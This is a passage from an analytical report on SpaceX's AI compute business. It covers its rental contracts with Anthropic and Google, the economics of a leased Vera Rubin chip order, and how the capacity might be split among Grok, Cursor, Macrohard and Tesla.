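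No known contract covers Vera Rubin chips or capacity that starts in 2027. Anthropic expects all its capacity in December 2026, and the first leased equipment isn't due until the first half of 2027. SpaceX might use some of the leased chips to make up for late deliveries, or Anthropic might ask to swap its older chips for new ones, but there is no public evidence of either.

The full contracts could contain more about this, but SpaceX has not filed them. A company normally has to file a contract if its business substantially depends on it, and staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, asked SpaceX about this in May. SpaceX replied that its business did not substantially depend on Anthropic, because either side could leave on 90 days' notice and SpaceX could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models.

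That reply is now harder to defend because more than a third of SpaceX's revenue apparently comes from Anthropic. It is still useful evidence about the chips, since SpaceX told a regulator that it could use the same capacity for either purpose.

### How much of the rental income is certain

Anthropic's payments of $3.1 billion a month come to about $37 billion a year, and Google's come to $11 billion. Together they are about half of the $100 billion in annualized revenue that SpaceX wants to reach in December. Finance chief Bret Johnsen said in August that cloud contracts and the Cursor purchase had made this target achievable, according to Fortune (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that SpaceX repeated the target without giving formal guidance for the year.

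Much less of this income is guaranteed. By Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the dates, Anthropic's payments would end between early April and the end of May 2027 if it gave notice as soon as it could. SpaceX would then receive $9 billion to $15.5 billion from Anthropic in 2027, depending on how the monthly price is divided between the agreements.

The cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter carried $14.1 billion in contracted sales, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's June terms and Google's agreement would bring in about $75 billion if both ran to the end, so SpaceX presumably counted only the payments that customers could not cancel.

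In August, Johnsen also mentioned $6.7 billion of new contracts covering six months. That may have been one of Anthropic's amendments, since six months from July would end in January 2027, when its first non-cancelable period expires.

The lease is much harder to leave, and SpaceX will owe rent until about 2032. Even if Anthropic and Google stay until 2029, SpaceX will have to find other users for the chips for the last two or three years of the lease.

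At full rates, the two contracts bring in about $12 billion a quarter, while the first quarterly lease payment is at most $3.2 billion. The contract income also has to cover electricity, financing and replacement for the chips those customers use. But if both customers stay, their payments could probably also cover the cost of the leased chips, even if SpaceX used them all for Grok.

### What SpaceX would have to charge

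The leased chips could also pay for themselves. To find the price at which they would, divide the yearly cost by the number of GPU-hours that SpaceX can sell:

Price per GPU-hour = yearly cost ÷ (GPUs × 8,760 hours × share rented out)

The lease costs an average of $12.06 billion a year, including the initial payments, and probably covers about 365,000 GPUs. If SpaceX rented out all of them all the time, it would need to charge $3.77 per GPU-hour to cover that cost. The price would be $4.38 at the lowest estimate of 314,000 GPUs and $3.06 at the highest estimate of 450,000.

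SpaceX would also pay up to $1.9 billion a year for electricity to run the chips, which raises the price to $4.37. The buildings and power equipment could cost about $21 billion at Bernstein's rate. Spread over 15 years, that adds $1.4 billion a year and raises the price to $4.80, not counting staff or interest on the buildings.

SpaceX doesn't have to rent out every chip if it can charge more:

| Price per GPU-hour | Share rented out to cover the lease | To cover electricity too | To cover buildings too |
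| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $4.00 | 94% | impossible | impossible |
| $5.27 (Anthropic's June price) | 72% | 83% | 91% |
| $8.00 | 47% | 55% | 60% |
| $11.46 (Google's price) | 33% | 38% | 42% |

SpaceX could probably charge more for Vera Rubin chips than Anthropic's June price, because customers should be willing to pay more for a faster chip. If it could charge what Google pays, renting out about 120,000 of the 365,000 GPUs would cover the lease and leave the rest for Grok.

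The prices SpaceX can charge could also fall, because rental prices usually drop as chips age and its competitors will also be installing Vera Rubin racks in 2027. But the rent SpaceX pays declines over time too. Excluding the initial payment, SpaceX would need to charge $3.91 per GPU-hour in the first year to cover that rent with every chip rented out. The price it needs drops to $3.44 in the third year and $2.25 in the fifth, when it makes only three payments.

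Cape Fear Advisors estimates that SpaceX's present revenue is about $15 a year for each watt of computing. The leased chips would use about 1.1 gigawatts before cooling, so at that rate they would bring in almost $17 billion a year, slightly more than the combined cost of the lease, electricity and buildings. Vera Rubin chips could well bring in more, because they do more computing per watt than SpaceX's current chips.

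Morningstar's estimate that SpaceX could recover the cost of its AI infrastructure in less than a month leaves out the cost of the chips. It uses a figure from an earlier draft of the prospectus, $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2, but the leased equipment alone will cost about $46 million per megawatt. The $2.7 million probably covers the buildings and their power and cooling systems. If so, SpaceX builds these for far less than Bernstein's rate implies, and the last column of the table is too pessimistic.

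The break-even price is low enough that renting out the leased chips looks like a good business at today's prices. But we can't infer from that price what share SpaceX plans to rent out. To break even, it would have to rent out between a third and nine-tenths of the chips, depending on the rental price, and it could keep more for itself by using its other income.

### Is SpaceX becoming a landlord for its rivals?

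The best evidence that SpaceX wants a lasting rental business is that, between May and October, it more than doubled the monthly value of its agreement with Anthropic instead of keeping its new chips for Grok. It also gave up some of its freedom to take the chips back. Under the June terms, either side could give notice from about August 2026, but the amended agreements moved that to January and March 2027.

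SpaceX plans to add to these two customers. Verdict reports that its listing documents mentioned similar future agreements with other companies. Musk said that only about 10% of the computing power available in 2027 would go to Grok training, which would leave plenty for more customers. SpaceX may also soon have fewer competitors, because neoclouds without other income are struggling to borrow.

It is also reasonable to think that SpaceX is renting out chips mostly to keep them in use until it needs them. On 28 May, Musk described the Anthropic deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on both sides. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A company that wanted only a steady customer would normally ask for a long commitment.

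SpaceX also says in its prospectus that it can use its computing for its own AI while offering customers access to "select compute capacity" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Its example of its own AI was Grok 5, which it was then training at Colossus 2. SpaceX could therefore use part of the site for Grok and rent out another part.

Musk had a good reason to ask for short terms even if he intended to stay in the rental business. He expects computing prices to rise, and a three-year contract would tie him to today's prices. The amended agreements could reflect such a price increase. Anthropic's total payments rose sharply, though it isn't known whether it now pays more per GPU.

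SpaceX seems to want a large rental business that it can shrink on short notice. For now, renting makes more financial sense, because customers pay immediately for computing that Grok might take months to turn into revenue. This could change if Grok became much more popular, or if Musk decided that a better model was worth the lost income. From early 2027, SpaceX could begin taking back the capacity it rents to Anthropic, just as the first leased chips arrive.

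SpaceX might not put customers on the new chips. Anthropic's and Google's software already runs on SpaceX's existing hardware, so the simplest plan might be to leave it there and add the Vera Rubin racks to Musk's training cluster. The leased chips would then be used for Grok while customers paid most of SpaceX's bills. SpaceX could instead rent the new racks to whoever pays most, since they are especially good at inference.

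### What happens if Anthropic leaves

SpaceX could quickly lose a lot of money if Anthropic stopped renting its computing power. At the December rate, Anthropic's payments would be $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the whole Super Intelligence segment took in during the third quarter. The segment's operating income that quarter was only $431 million, so without those payments it would almost certainly return to a loss until SpaceX found other customers.

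Anthropic has other suppliers. *Anthropic's $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX's AI Profit* (Parekh, 2026) reports that it may spend up to $750 billion on computing in the coming years. That includes $111 billion with Google Cloud, $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business and more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips supplied by Broadcom. As these suppliers deliver more capacity, Anthropic will have less need to rent from SpaceX, a direct competitor.

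Anthropic might also struggle to pay. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, while six months at SpaceX's full rate will cost $18.6 billion. This comparison makes its position look worse than it is, because its revenue is growing very fast and in October it was weeks away from a stock market listing that Parekh expected to set a record. But it could afford all its contracts only if the growth continued or investors kept providing money.

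So far, Anthropic has rented more from SpaceX each time the two companies changed their agreements. It seems unlikely to leave in early 2027 with demand for Claude still rising. A partial cut seems more likely, since Anthropic can cancel each of its agreements with SpaceX separately.

SpaceX told the SEC that it could easily find another customer if Anthropic left. That is plausible if Anthropic leaves for cheaper computing, since many other companies are short of chips, but less so if it leaves because demand for AI has fallen, since other potential customers would be cutting back too. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX's expansion needs customers outside the technology sector, and SpaceX has not shown how much revenue it gets from them, according to EconoTimes.

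SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, not counting securities, according to its quarterly report. That would cover the lease for about four years if the company spent it on nothing else, but it expects to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects in the fourth quarter alone.

If Anthropic left, SpaceX would get back 550,000 to 810,000 GPUs, more than the whole lease is likely to provide. SpaceX would have a strong reason to keep using the leased chips and turn off older ones first.

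## Grok, Cursor and the other AI work of Musk's companies

SpaceX will probably use some of the leased chips for its own AI. It is training Grok 5 now and should finish before most of the chips arrive, so they are more likely to be used for later Grok models and AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own). SpaceX's products would have to grow very quickly to need the whole order.

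No public source says the lease will pay for any particular project, but some projects are more closely connected than others to the Vera Rubin chips due in 2027.

| Project | What it needs chips for | Link to the 2027 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok models after Grok 5 | Training | Musk wants a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units |
| Grok 5 | Training now, running from early 2027 | Plausible for running it |
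| Grok Bot | Running agents for businesses | Musk expects it to use most of SpaceX's computing eventually, but named no chips |
| Grok chatbot | Answering users | Plausible |
| Grok Imagine | Making images and video | Plausible, but less so since the layoffs in November |
| Cursor | Running coding models, some training | Plausible |
| Macrohard | Training and running agents | Plausible |
| Tesla's cars and robots | Training | Unlikely without a merger |

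### The next Grok models

Grok 4.5, which SpaceX called its most powerful model so far, came out in July 2026. It has 1.5 trillion parameters and was trained partly on Cursor's coding data, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*. Versions of a later model, Grok 4.8, were still in testing on 7 December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), a Chinese article about Musk's plans.

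On 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8 could not beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which he called a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should beat it, perhaps in two or three months, which would be January or February 2027.

Musk had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. In November 2025 he said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as the model underlying Grok 3 and Grok 4. In April 2026 he said SpaceX was training seven models at once at Colossus 2, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. He did not say which would become Grok 5, and SpaceX has not published Grok 5's final size or training computation.

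All the chips Musk has listed at Colossus 2 are from the Blackwell generation. If Grok 5 is late again, SpaceX could use some of the leased chips to finish it, but they should matter more for later models.

A shortage of chips does not seem to be the main reason for the delay. Under the assumptions of Nvidia's example training run, Colossus 2 as it stood in June could do the main run for a 6-trillion-parameter model in about six days. Experiments, failed runs and later training add a lot of time, and Anthropic's rental of part of the site leaves fewer chips for the work, but together these would have to add about a year to explain the delay.

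Software may explain more of it. Musk said in December that his team had spent six to eight months rewriting from scratch the programs it uses to train and run models, with help from engineers who had worked on Starlink and Starship.

Musk still seems to see computing power as SpaceX's way to catch up. On 25 September he posted a count of the company's chips and said it could lead in AI in about six months if it kept up its momentum, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026). He pointed out that SpaceX's AI business was only three years old, while Anthropic and OpenAI had been working for six to ten years.

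SpaceX may not need ever larger models to do this. Grok 4.5 has half as many parameters as the model underlying Grok 4. 新智元 also mentions GLM-5.4, a Chinese model with 750 billion parameters. It reportedly performs like models with 2 trillion to 3 trillion parameters because it passes data through some of its layers repeatedly.

SpaceX could instead put the new chips into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training software rewards good answers. Musk credited this method with steady improvements in Grok 4.5. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is the same work as inference, so Vera Rubin's advantage in inference would help too.

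The glossary in SpaceX's *S-1/A* defines an AI training cluster as a system for "training and running advanced AI models", so the term covers more than training. Musk said he wanted the 440,000-unit cluster to improve Grok, but SpaceX could also use it to run Grok for users between training runs.

### Running Grok for its users

The investor Tunguz calculates that the 117 million people who used Grok's AI features each month were about 21% of the 550 million monthly users of X and Grok. SpaceX counts anyone who used the service at least once in 30 days, so probably far fewer people rely on Grok every day.

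To see how many racks these users might need, suppose that each of the 117 million sends 100 requests a month and that Grok reads and writes 5,000 tokens per request. Both numbers are guesses, and probably generous ones. A model does about two calculations per active parameter for each token, so for a model with 10 trillion parameters, a tenth of them active:

- Tokens: 117 million × 100 × 5,000 ÷ 2.63 million seconds in a month = 22 million a second
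- Calculations: 22 million × 2 × 1 trillion = 4.4 × 10¹⁹ a second
- Racks, at 5% of their maximum 8-bit speed: 4.4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (0.05 × 1.26 × 10¹⁸) = about 700

The 5% allows for time spent waiting for memory and for spare capacity in busy hours. The result is about 14% of the roughly 5,000 racks in the lease. A model the size of Grok 4.5 would need only about 100 racks. Even with the larger model, chat would have to grow about sevenfold to fill the leased chips.

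Agents could use far more tokens, since an agent that writes software may read files, write code, test it and try again for hours. If one Grok Bot processed 10 million tokens a day, a rack could run about 270 of them at the same 5% speed, and all the leased racks could run about 1.4 million. The number could be higher because agents often reread the same text, and software can store part of that work for reuse.

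SpaceX would have to earn about $8,700 a year from each of those 1.4 million agents to cover the average cost of the lease, or about $11,000 with electricity and buildings. Businesses might well pay that for a virtual employee that did its job. But SpaceX seems much less likely to sell 1.4 million of them in 2027, since as of October it had deployed Grok Bot with only a few trusted customers.

SpaceX also sells Grok to companies, governments and software developers, and its Imagine system generates pictures and video. In November SpaceX laid off about 60 people, most of the Imagine team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. The layoffs make Imagine a less obvious use for the new chips, even though video takes much more computing per request than text.

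A few employees are keeping Grok Imagine's video service running for users, and its future is uncertain, according to 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026). A team that small is unlikely to train large new video models, so SpaceX may have freed some of its existing chips for other work.

### Cursor and Macrohard

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor around 15 August. *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026) relays five unnamed insiders' account of Musk's first meeting with the staff. He reportedly told them that xAI had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing. The purchase was his way to catch up with OpenAI and especially Anthropic in coding.

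Cursor already has customers whom SpaceX would otherwise have to find for Grok. It reported more than $1 billion of annualized revenue in November 2025, long before the purchase. At that time programmers could choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which ran them on computers they owned or rented. If SpaceX moves Cursor users' requests to Grok, it will process them on its own chips and no longer have to pay other developers to handle them.

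But programmers have to want Grok, and Musk's own assessment of Grok 4.8 and Opus 5.5 suggests that many would still choose Claude. Anthropic might then run some of their requests on chips it rents from SpaceX, so the same hardware could serve Cursor's users whether they choose Grok or Claude.

Macrohard is more ambitious and less defined. SpaceX describes it as a platform under development that will imitate digital work, help people operate computers and create "a fully AI-operated software company". That would require many agents working at once. Grok Bot and Macrohard are both supposed to do office work on a computer, so Grok Bot may be an early version of Macrohard, though it may also be a separate product.

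The description includes no launch date or number of chips. Heffernan mentions a warehouse in Memphis with MACROHARD painted on it, but the name isn't evidence of what the computers inside are doing. SpaceX also calls one of its data halls MiniHard, so the names may just be jokes about Microsoft.

### Tesla's cars and robots

Tesla mostly uses its own computers. At the end of 2024 it reported that it had finished Cortex, a cluster of about 50,000 H100 GPUs at its Texas factory, which it uses to train its driving software. Its cars and its humanoid robot, Optimus, run the finished models on built-in chips that Tesla designs, so they don't need the Memphis data center to operate.

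Tesla could still use SpaceX's chips for training. In 2024, Tesla's Cortex cluster had about as much computing power as 80 Vera Rubin racks, less than 2% of the leased equipment. Tesla has expanded its computing since then, but even ten times Cortex's 2024 computing power would take up only about 16% of the leased equipment.

For now, Tesla's known connection to SpaceX's chips is through its use of Grok. Tesla employees were among the first to test Grok 4.5, which presumably ran on SpaceX's computers.

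Musk has moved chips between his companies before. CNBC reported in June 2024 that he had told Nvidia to send 12,000 H100s intended for Tesla to X and xAI instead. He said Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. He might similarly send SpaceX's chips to Tesla if Tesla had a finished data hall in 2027 and SpaceX did not, but both companies now have public shareholders who would expect a contract and a fair price.

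In October 2026 Musk confirmed talks about merging Tesla and SpaceX. A merged company could assign chips to cars, robots or Grok without a contract between separate businesses. It could also put SpaceX's racks at Tesla's sites, if the lessor allowed it. But a merger of this size would need approval from shareholders and regulators, and the first leased chips would probably arrive before then.

### How SpaceX divides its computing power

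Musk's September post allows a better estimate of how much computing power SpaceX keeps for itself. He listed 230,000 chips at Colossus 1, mostly H100s, and 550,000 GB200s and GB300s at Colossus 2. He planned to add three groups of 220,000 GB300s by the end of December, which would bring the total to 1.44 million.

| User | Chips at the end of 2026 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 550,000 to 810,000 | 38% to 56% |
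| Google | about 110,000 | 8% |
| SpaceX and any other customers | 520,000 to 780,000 | 36% to 54% |

The range for Anthropic is the rough estimate based on its monthly bill. By Musk's counts, the two customers use 46% to 64% of the chips, a somewhat smaller share than by Epoch AI's lower count. If SpaceX installs fewer GB300s than planned, its own share will be smaller. Some of the chips in that share may be idle.

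Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1, so the chips SpaceX keeps for itself are nearly all from the Blackwell generation. They should have as much computing power as about 1.3 million to 2 million H100s. If SpaceX also kept all the leased chips, which are equivalent to about 3.2 million H100s, the computing power for its own AI would roughly triple.

SpaceX's own AI products don't yet bring in enough money to pay for the lease, which costs about $12 billion a year. Excluding advertising and Anthropic's payments, the Super Intelligence segment had about $2 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or $8 billion a year. SpaceX owned Cursor for only half of that quarter, so current revenue is probably higher, but the $2 billion also includes payments from any smaller rental customers.

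Grok alone was bringing in less than $1 billion a year in May, according to an estimate in Fortune (2026), which also reported that Grok was not using all of Colossus 1's capacity. SpaceX has since added Cursor and Grok Bot, so the spare capacity in May is weak evidence that the company will have too much in 2027.

Musk has also been willing to lose money on AI. xAI lost $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to TechCrunch. The Standard reported that when the prospectus revealed that Anthropic was renting Colossus, Musk wrote that it remained to be seen whether his AI would be the best, "but I will never give up".

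Musk also reserved the right to take back capacity from AI companies, according to AllMind AI. That could mean Grok comes first when chips are short. But the same summary says he would supply companies whose conduct was good for humanity, so he may have reserved the right because of how customers might behave.

More recently, Musk has put more pressure on SpaceX's own engineers. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that he called wasting GPUs a firing offense and warned that renting them out might be more profitable than developing new AI. Udinmwen also says that SpaceX makes more than half its money from these rentals. That share is too high for the third quarter, when the whole Super Intelligence segment, which also includes Grok, Cursor and advertising, provided about 52% of revenue.

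The warning makes sense at current prices. At the rate Google pays, an experiment that uses 1,000 GPUs for a week costs SpaceX about $1.9 million in lost rent. Musk seems to want to set aside a limited share of the chips for training Grok, and to give chips to his other projects only if their use is worth what a customer would pay. He might still protect a favored project such as Grok Bot for a while, but the cuts at Imagine suggest that he won't protect every project.

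Knuhtsen and colleagues expect SpaceX to become the world's largest AI cloud and think its plans for 2027 could lead to more than $300 billion of revenue a year. That would be about $30 a watt each year on 10 gigawatts of new computing. Google already pays roughly $50 a watt each year, assuming each of its GPUs uses about 1.9 kilowatts, so the forecast depends more on finding enough customers than on raising prices. Johnson, the analyst quoted by Michigan Public, is less enthusiastic about rental as a long-term business.

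Grok 5 could change how many chips SpaceX uses itself and how many it rents out, just as the leased chips begin to arrive. If the model attracts many business customers early in 2027, SpaceX will need racks to run it. Its GB300 racks have as much fast memory as the Vera Rubin racks, so they could also run a 10-trillion-parameter model, but the Vera Rubin racks would use less electricity. If Grok 5 disappoints, SpaceX would have more chips to rent out, though Musk might use more of them to train the next model.
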